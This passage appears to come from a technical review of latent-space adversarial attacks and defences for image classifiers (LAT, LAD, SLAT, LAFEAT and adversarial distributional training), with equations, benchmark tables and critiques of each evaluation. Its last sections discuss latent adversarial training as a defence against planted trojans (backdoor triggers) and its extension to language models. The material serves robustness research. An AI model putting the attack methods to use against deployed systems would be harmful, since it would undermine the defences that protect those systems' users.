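Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, changed a classifier's hidden features directly, whereas FDA moves them by changing the image's pixels. They found that small changes to the hidden features still fooled classifiers that had been adversarially trained to resist pixel changes. Their remedy, latent adversarial training (LAT), attacks the hidden features as well as the pixels during training.

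### Attacking each layer separately

Any layer $l$ divides a classifier into two parts,

$$f(x) = r_l\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

where $f_l$ computes the hidden features and $r_l$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into a label. An experimenter can attack $r_l$ as if it were a complete classifier that takes features as its input. The difficulty is to choose a budget, because a change of 0.1 may be huge in one layer and negligible in another. Kumari and colleagues first attacked the pixels of the test images and measured how far this moved the features in each layer. They then set each layer's budget in proportion to the average movement:

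$$\epsilon_l \;\propto\; \text{mean}_x \, \|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_\infty$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked version of the test image $x$. With this budget they ran PGD on the features instead of the pixels.

The later parts of the adversarially trained networks were less accurate under attack than the networks as a whole. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. The pattern was the same on every dataset tested.

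This comparison gives the attacker in the hidden layer a lot of extra freedom. Suppose two features both equal the value of one pixel, and the classifier's score is 0.1 plus the first feature minus the second. Changing the pixel by 0.1 moves both features by the same amount, so the score stays at 0.1. An attacker who can move each feature separately by 0.1 can lower the first and raise the second, which brings the score to −0.1 and flips the label. No change to the pixel could do this. The budget also lets every feature move as far as the feature that moved most under the pixel attack. Some of the measured weakness therefore involves feature values that no image within the pixel budget would produce.

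Kumari and colleagues also estimated how steeply each part of the network responds to its input. If $L$ stands for the steepest response, then

$$L_f \le L_{r_l} \cdot L_{f_l}$$

so a network whose two parts are both smooth must be smooth as a whole. The reverse doesn't hold, since early layers that damp a perturbation can make up for later layers that amplify it. The estimates fit this picture. The complete networks were less steep after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but their later parts showed no such pattern. However, the estimates used random noise around each input, which tends to miss the steepest direction.

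### Reaching the weak features from the pixels

An attacker who can change only pixels benefits from a weak layer only if some allowed image produces the harmful features. Kumari and colleagues tested this with their Latent Attack, which alternates between two steps. It first runs PGD on the features to find a small change $\Delta$ that makes $r_l$ give a wrong label. It then looks for a change $\mu$ to the pixels that produces the altered features:

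$$\min_{\|\mu\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big| f_l(x+\mu) - \big(f_l(x) + \Delta\big) \big|$$

The second step is feature matching, except that the attacker computes the destination instead of taking it from a target image.

Against adversarially trained networks, the attack was about as strong as PGD on the pixels. It reduced accuracy on MNIST to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for PGD with 100 steps. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced accuracy to 22.87%, compared with 23.01% for PGD with 10 steps. On CIFAR-10 it was marginally weaker, leaving accuracy at 47.46% compared with 47.41% for PGD. The advantage on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the gain from running PGD for longer. In a separate test on a similar network, increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 22.72% to 22.21%.

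The attack worked best through the first layer on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and through the second on CIFAR-10. These layers are close to the pixels, but the features in deeper layers were more fragile. If an attacker could easily produce the harmful features in the deeper layers, attacks through those layers should have worked best. Either no image within the pixel budget produces those features, or the second step of the attack doesn't find one that does.

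### Latent adversarial training

LAT fine-tunes a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For each batch of images, it computes one PGD attack on the pixels, giving a change $\delta$, and another on the features of a chosen layer, giving a change $\Delta$. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

$$\omega\, J\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\omega)\, J\big(r_l(f_l(x)+\Delta),\, y\big)$$

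where $J$ is the classification loss and $y$ the true label. The method recalculates the feature budget for each batch, so the network can't escape the attack simply by making its activations larger.

The best value of $\omega$ was 0.2. In the published algorithm, this puts 20% of the weight on the pixel attack and 80% on the feature attack. However, the discussion of the experiments describes $\omega$ as the weight of the feature loss relative to the pixel loss, and reports that robustness rises with $\omega$ and then levels off. This discussion makes more sense if 0.2 was the weight on the feature attack, because $\omega = 1$ in the algorithm is ordinary adversarial training, which was clearly less robust.

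Fine-tuning took one to five passes through the training data. Kumari and colleagues compared LAT with the same amount of additional ordinary adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine.

| Data | Under PGD, ordinary | Under PGD, LAT | Clean images, ordinary | Clean images, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
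| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 54.58% | 60.23% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 94.21% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

LAT raised accuracy under attack on all five datasets. The abstract also claims a minor improvement in accuracy on clean images, but LAT improved clean accuracy only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Restricted ImageNet, LAT lowered it by about two percentage points.

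A further control shows that the features have to move in a harmful direction. When Kumari and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features instead of attacking them, the CIFAR-10 result was 46.99%, slightly below ordinary training. A single sign step on the features brought it to only 48.83%, so a weak attack wasn't enough either.

On CIFAR-10, the benefit of LAT increased with depth up to layer 11 and then declined. The published results use the best layer for each dataset, from layer 2 on MNIST to layer 11 on CIFAR-10. Selecting the layer after seeing the results could have inflated the gains, but another experiment suggests that this selection didn't matter much. In that experiment, LAT picked one of four layers at random at each training step and reached 53.50% on CIFAR-10.

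LAT can be useful even if the Latent Attack could not exploit the deeper layers, because training the later part of a network to tolerate a large set of altered features also covers the smaller set that real images produce. The Gaussian control rules out a general benefit from disturbing the features, but the experiments don't show which fragile features mattered for the pixel attacks.

The LAT paper, a work on defence, dates from May 2019. The AdvGAN++ attack followed three months later and took the paper's finding as a premise.

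### Decoding altered features into training images

In July 2019, Zhou, Tsang and Yin introduced Latent Adversarial Defence (LAD) in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, aiming to harden a classifier before its owner offers it to the public as an online service. (Xiaowei Zhou, the first author, did not write the 2018 paper on feature disruption.) They argued that adversarial training on one kind of pixel noise prepares a network only for that kind, and that altering features would produce more varied training images.

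A classifier has no decoder, so LAD trains one. The generator $G$ learns to reconstruct each training image from the features of one of the classifier's last layers:

$$\min_G \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - G(f_l(x_i))\|_p^p$$

The second step fits a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two classes by a flat boundary, to the features of 20 to 200 images. The direction $d$ perpendicular to this boundary is the shortest way from one class to the other. A vector of attention weights $a$ gives more influence to some features than to others. LAD then moves an image's features by a strength $s$ and decodes them:

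$$x' = G\big(f_l(x) + s\,(a \odot d)\big)$$

Finally, LAD fine-tunes the classifier on equal parts of original and generated images, giving each generated image the label of its original. LAT instead inserts altered features into the network without generating an image. LAD is closer to editing a latent code, with the classifier's own layers serving as the encoder.

LAD's weak point is that it keeps the original label on images meant to move towards another class, and at some strength they become pictures of that class. Zhou and colleagues show a 0 that changes into a 5 and concede that people would find the images at strengths 9 and 11 ambiguous. In another series, which runs from 1 to 7, they expected people to read the image at strength 14 as a 7, but LAD would still train the classifier to call it a 1. At strength 20 the attack success rate was close to 100%, though in many of those cases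 the classifier was probably right. Accuracy on clean digits also fell as the strength of the training images increased.

For the main MNIST test, Zhou and colleagues trained on a mixture of strengths between 0.1 and 20. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under several attacks, before and after LAD. The JSMA attack changes a few influential pixels. The CelebA task is to tell smiling faces from others.

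| Data and attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign method | 1.77% | 21.67% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 8.71% | 39.89% |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.6% | 9.44% |
| SVHN, fast gradient sign method | 17.20% | 21.60% |
| SVHN, PGD | 30.40% | 32.56% |
| CelebA, fast gradient sign method | 52.75% | 50.90% |
| CelebA, PGD | 12.25% | 11.75% |

These gains are small by the standards of 2019. An MNIST classifier with 9.44% accuracy against PGD has almost no protection. The adversarially trained classifier in the LAT experiments was 93.75% accurate under the same pixel budget of 0.3, and the differences between the two networks are too small to explain this gap. On faces, LAD made the classifier slightly less accurate against both attacks.

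Even the small gains are probably overstated. Zhou and colleagues generated the adversarial images against the original classifier and then tested the fine-tuned one on them, so they measured how well the attacks transferred. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned classifier would attack it directly. The SVHN attacks also look weak, because PGD, which takes many steps, did less damage to the original classifier than a single sign step.

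Zhou and colleagues report that LAD raised accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 99.13% to 99.34%, while fine-tuning on other kinds of adversarial examples lowered it. However, they made LAD's training images from 500 test-set digits and then measured accuracy on the full test set. They say they used test images because the training data are usually inaccessible when someone shares a model, but in their scenario the defender is the service provider, who trained the model.

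LAD takes extra work to set up because the defender has to train the generator, which took 1,000 passes through the data on MNIST, and find boundaries between the classes. The finished classifier runs as fast as before. Zhou and colleagues considered this an advantage over input purification, which has to process every incoming image.

LAD could not have been a response to AdvGAN++, which appeared a month later, although Guo and colleagues describe AdvGAN++ in their survey just before they present LAD as a response to emerging threats. The only latent-space attack that Zhou and colleagues include in their comparison of methods is the 2018 search of a GAN's codes by Song and colleagues. They developed LAD because they objected that this search ignores where the decision boundary lies. LAD was therefore a response to an earlier generator attack, but not to one in the survey's account.

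### One step instead of seven

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every training step contains several attack steps, each with its own gradient computation. Replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method greatly reduces the computation, but the network can then lose all its robustness within a single pass through the data, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

The sign method moves to the edge of the budget in one step, on the assumption that the loss rises linearly. Suppose the loss along this path is 0.1 at the original image, 3 halfway to the edge and 0.2 at the edge. Training uses only the loss of 0.2, as if the image were safe, but an attacker who takes smaller steps finds the point where the loss is 3. A network can learn to bend its loss in this way because doing so lowers the training loss as effectively as becoming robust.

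Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used hidden features to keep the loss straighter. Their method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), first runs the network forwards and backwards on a clean image. The backward pass has to compute a gradient for every hidden layer on its way to the pixels, so these gradients cost nothing extra. SLAT turns them into sign perturbations for a chosen set of layers $K$, which includes the input as layer 0:

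$$\delta_k = \eta_k\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{f_k(x)} J\big), \qquad k \in K$$

It then runs the network forwards again, adding $\delta_k$ to the activations at each of these layers, and updates the weights to reduce the resulting loss. In the experiments, $K$ consisted of the input and two early layers, and every $\eta_k$ was 8/255.

To a first approximation, the perturbations raise the loss by

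$$\sum_{k \in K} \eta_k \, \|\nabla_{f_k(x)} J\|_1$$

For example, if a layer has two activations with gradients 3 and −1, a step of 0.1 moves the first up and the second down. Both changes raise the loss, by a total of $0.1 \times (3+1) = 0.4$. Training against these perturbations therefore penalises large gradients in the chosen layers. Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients also make the loss less curved, which the sign method depends on. They approximate the curvature by a product of gradients, which is a rough assumption, but their measurements agree with the argument. After SLAT, the gradients in the perturbed layers were smaller than with the other methods, and plots of the loss were almost perfectly straight in the adversarial direction.

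The comparison used CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same network for every method and a single graphics card. The table includes results under AutoAttack, which includes one attack that needs no gradients.

| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 50 steps and 10 restarts | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 steps | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383.2 |
| Sign method with gradient alignment | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 297.9 |
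| Free adversarial training | 76.57% | 44.15% | 41.02% | 119.4 |
| Sign method | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 100.5 |
| Sign method with random start | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 99.7 |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 104.6 |

SLAT took little longer than the plain sign method and did not collapse as that method did. It was about four percentage points less robust than PGD training, which took nearly four times as long. Gradient alignment, which directly penalises changes in the gradient's direction near an image, was also more robust than SLAT but took almost three times as long. The abstract's claim that SLAT outperforms the best accelerated methods is therefore true only of methods about as fast as SLAT.

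The harder datasets gave similar results. On CIFAR-100, SLAT reached 23.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.00% for PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, SLAT reached 16.38% after about 13 hours of training, and PGD training reached 18.78% after about 52 hours. The plain sign method averaged 6.63% on Tiny ImageNet with a standard deviation of 9.38, so some of its runs must have collapsed. SLAT's standard deviation was 0.16, which is good support for the title's claim of reliability.

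An ablation supports Park and Lee's explanation that the hidden perturbations prevented the collapse. Training with the sign method and a random start gave 3.90% accuracy against PGD, which rose to 44.95% when they added perturbations in the hidden layers. Reducing the sign method's step by a tenth, another proposed remedy, gave only 3.09%.

SLAT needs to perturb early layers, whereas LAT worked best deep in the network. Moving SLAT's perturbations from the first two groups of layers to later ones brought the collapse back, with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Perturbing early and late layers together gave 43.58%, close to the original result, but lowered accuracy on clean images to 81.41%. LAT doesn't have to prevent a collapse because it starts with a network that PGD training has already made robust. SLAT trains from scratch with a one-step attack, and Park and Lee conjecture that perturbing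 an early layer makes the response of all later layers more linear.

The size of the perturbations could also explain part of the difference. SLAT uses the same step of 8/255 in every layer, but activations in different layers can have very different ranges, so a step that matters in an early layer may be negligible in a late one. LAT avoids this by measuring how far a pixel attack moves the features.

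### Gradients from the hidden layers of defended networks

*LAFEAT* (2021) shows that an attacker can exploit hidden features without altering them directly. Yu, Gao and Xu suspected that some defences performed well only because their developers had tested them with PGD on the network's output. They instead attached a small classifier to an intermediate layer and ran PGD on the pixels to raise that classifier's loss. The resulting images also made the full network fail.

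They tried this on seven published defences that had been reported as highly robust against PGD: Neural Level Sets, Feature Scattering, Adversarial Interpolation Training, Sensible Adversarial Learning, Manifold Regularization, Prototype Conformity Loss and Stylized Adversarial Defense. In most models the weakest point was the second-to-last block of layers, but in the model trained with Prototype Conformity Loss it was the sixth from the end.

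LAFEAT turns this observation into a complete attack. For each block of layers, the attacker averages every feature channel over the image and trains one linear layer to predict the class from these averages. The defended network's own weights stay fixed. The attacker then combines the logits $u$ of the network with the logits $u_l$ of one attached classifier and looks for

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; J\!\left(\beta\,\frac{u(x')}{\sigma} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{u_l(x')}{\sigma_l},\; y\right)$$

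Here $\sigma$ and $\sigma_l$ are the margins by which the true class leads the next one, and $\beta$ is a weight for which the attacker tries several values. If the attached classifier already gives a wrong label, the attack targets only the output. The attack stops as soon as the output is wrong.

Dividing by the margin keeps the gradient large enough to use. With two classes and a margin of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about two billionths, and the gradient of the ordinary loss is equally small. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the gradient can be rounded to zero. After the division, the margin is 1 and the wrong class has a probability of 27%, so the gradient is much larger.

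LAFEAT needs only a single linear classifier with one output per class, because it has full access to the network it attacks and any wrong label counts as a success. FDA needs a classifier for each target class in order to fool another network.

Yu and colleagues report that LAFEAT, with 100 steps per run, was stronger than AutoAttack across many defences and needed fewer computations in the worst case. Its use of hidden features accounts for only part of this strength. LAFEAT also uses momentum, reduces the step size over time, rescales the loss and, in its strongest versions, tries every wrong class as a target in turn. Comparing it with plain PGD therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hidden features.

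The size of the drop is clearest for Feature Scattering. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) had already tested this method with several attacks, including an earlier one that works through features. The table compares Feature Scattering with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The worst case counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack.

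| Attack | Feature Scattering | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 70.85% | 50.03% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 68.81% | 49.40% |
| PGD with a margin loss | 58.46% | 50.23% |
| Feature attack | 37.45% | 50.46% |
| Worst case | 37.40% | 48.26% |

Feature Scattering seems to beat ordinary adversarial training by about 20 percentage points under PGD, but it loses by 13 under the feature attack. The feature attack did no more damage than PGD to the network with ordinary adversarial training, so attacking hidden features isn't generally more effective. It helps where the gradient of the output misleads the attacker. Changing the loss at the output, without using hidden features, removed 12 points of Feature Scattering's apparent robustness.

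The success of LAFEAT and the feature attack is mainly evidence that earlier tests were weak. The images they find stay within the pixel budget, and the complete network mislabels them, so the network was never robust to them and PGD had failed to find them. Athalye and colleagues likewise designed attacks for PixelDefend and Defense-GAN that exposed weaknesses earlier tests had missed.

Yu and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers should no longer judge robustness by treating the network as a whole. This is good advice for designing attacks, but it goes too far as a definition of robustness, because an error in a classifier attached to a hidden layer does no harm if the network's final answer stays correct. The attacker also builds that classifier, and it may be easier to fool than the layers that follow it. Showing that the features themselves are at fault would require comparing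 LAFEAT with an attack that has the same loss, steps and targets but uses only the network's output.

### Training on a distribution of attacks

Dong and colleagues proposed adversarial distributional training (ADT) partly because defences such as Feature Scattering were fragile. They argued that training with one attack can leave a network open to others, and that repeating PGD from different random starts tends to produce similar perturbations. ADT therefore learns a distribution of perturbations for each training image, which is an attack distribution in the sense of NAttack. These perturbations change the image's pixels and are not applied to the hidden features.

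The network's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{p_i} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_i}\big[J(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i)\big] + \lambda\, H(p_i) \Big\}$$

where $p_i$ is a distribution over perturbations within the budget and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy term the distribution would shrink to a point. If one perturbation has a loss of 3 and another a loss of 2, the average is highest when the first has all the probability, and ADT becomes ordinary adversarial training. With $\lambda = 1$, the best distribution gives the first a probability of 73% and the second 27%.

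The entropy term has a large effect even at $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Dong and colleagues used, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the entropies of independent perturbations add up. Making the distribution narrower by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in every coordinate lowers the entropy by 3,072 and the entropy term by about 31, far more than the loss can usually gain from the narrowing.

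The simplest version of ADT draws a perturbation as

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(u), \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \text{diag}(\sigma^2))$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so every draw stays within the budget. For each image, ADT adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over seven gradient steps and averages five draws at each step, which makes it about five times as slow as training with seven-step PGD. A second version saves time by training a generator that takes an image and outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A third version gives the generator random noise and has it output the perturbation itself, so the distribution needn't be Gaussian.

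On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy was 50.56% for the first version, 50.04% for the second and 49.81% for the third, compared with 48.26% for ordinary adversarial training. Making the distribution more flexible did not help further. The first version also raised worst-case accuracy from 24.49% to 27.13% on CIFAR-100, and from 73.38% to 75.55% on SVHN with a smaller budget. Attacks that used only queries were weaker than those that used gradients, as expected if the gradients are reliable.

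The learned distributions were only slightly stronger attacks than PGD. Against the ordinary adversarially trained network, the first version left 49.97% accuracy and PGD left 50.03%. Its perturbations were more varied, averaging 1.95 apart, compared with 1.56 for PGD. Dong and colleagues credit the gain in robustness to this variety, which smooths the loss over a larger region around each image. Their experiments with $\lambda$ fit this explanation, since more entropy generally improved robustness up to a point.

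*Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally* (2021) presents another of these distributional defences, but it works with latent distributions, as its title indicates.

### What stronger baselines do to the gains

The experiments by Dong and colleagues also allow another look at LAT. They tested a publicly released network with ordinary adversarial training and 87.25% accuracy on clean images. Kumari and colleagues started from a network with the same design and the same accuracy to two decimal places, so it is probably the same one. The comparison on CIFAR-10 uses PGD with 100 steps.

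| Network | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Released network, as tested by Dong and colleagues | 45.33% |
| Dong and colleagues' own run of adversarial training | 49.40% |
| Adversarial training with early stopping and tuned weight decay | 54.20% |
| LAT | 53.04% |

Rerunning ordinary adversarial training recovered about half of LAT's advantage over the released network. Stopping the training at the right time and choosing a suitable penalty on large weights recovered all of it, although that network was also somewhat larger. LAT may still improve a well-trained network, since it improved a network that further ordinary training did not, but its gain of 6.7 percentage points over a weak baseline doesn't show by how much.

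ADT's gain shrank in the same way. Its first version scored 55.01% under 100 steps of PGD, only 0.8 points more than well-tuned ordinary adversarial training. When added to TRADES, ADT kept a lead of 1.6 points in the worst case.

AutoAttack usually finds more errors than PGD, even in sound defences. In Park and Lee's tests, it lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network by 3 points more than PGD did, and that of SLAT by 2.4 points more. LAT was first evaluated before AutoAttack appeared in 2020. A similar drop would leave LAT with an accuracy of roughly 50%. A collapse like that of Feature Scattering is unlikely, because Kumari and colleagues ran three kinds of black-box attack and LAT did better than ordinary adversarial training against all of them.

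SLAT has the strongest evidence of these methods, because Park and Lee reported AutoAttack results from the start and retrained every competing method with the same network and settings. They also make a more modest claim, that SLAT provides most of the robustness of PGD training in about a quarter of the time.

### Preparing for failures nobody has specified

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses LAT for a different purpose, which is to guard against failures that developers don't know about when they train a model. One example is a trojan, a hidden rule that someone plants in a network by tampering with its training data, so that a certain trigger produces a wrong answer. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training images.

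The experiment used a ResNet-50 and a version of ImageNet with eight planted trojans. Four had patches of 64 by 64 pixels as triggers, and the other four had natural features that some photographs already contained. Each trigger made the network output a wrong label that the experimenters had chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the network for one pass through clean images, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the hidden features. LAT perturbed the activations after the last convolutional blocks.

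They tested each network on clean images, on images altered by 18 kinds of attack not used in training, and on images with the triggers. Because a stronger perturbation in training usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, they plotted each method's best combinations of clean and robust accuracy and measured the area under the curve. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for the 18 attacks and for the patch trojans. For the natural-feature trojans, the difference was only 1.5%. These percentages compare the sizes of the two methods' improvements and are not percentage-point gains in accuracy.

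The main objection to the 2019 measurements becomes an advantage in this use of LAT. An attacker limited to small pixel changes probably couldn't have produced many of the altered features in those tests. But a trojan's trigger isn't limited in this way, and a patch of 64 by 64 pixels can produce features that no faint perturbation would. If a defender doesn't know which inputs will arrive, it makes sense to train the later layers on features that no known attack produces.

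Researchers have since applied LAT to language models, where the form of the input gives them another reason to perturb hidden activations. Text is discrete, so a trainer can't change a word by a small amount in the direction of a gradient, but the model's activations are continuous and can be perturbed with the same gradient methods as an image classifier's features. As with images, some perturbed activations may not correspond to any possible input, so a language model's resistance to them can't replace a test with actual prompts.
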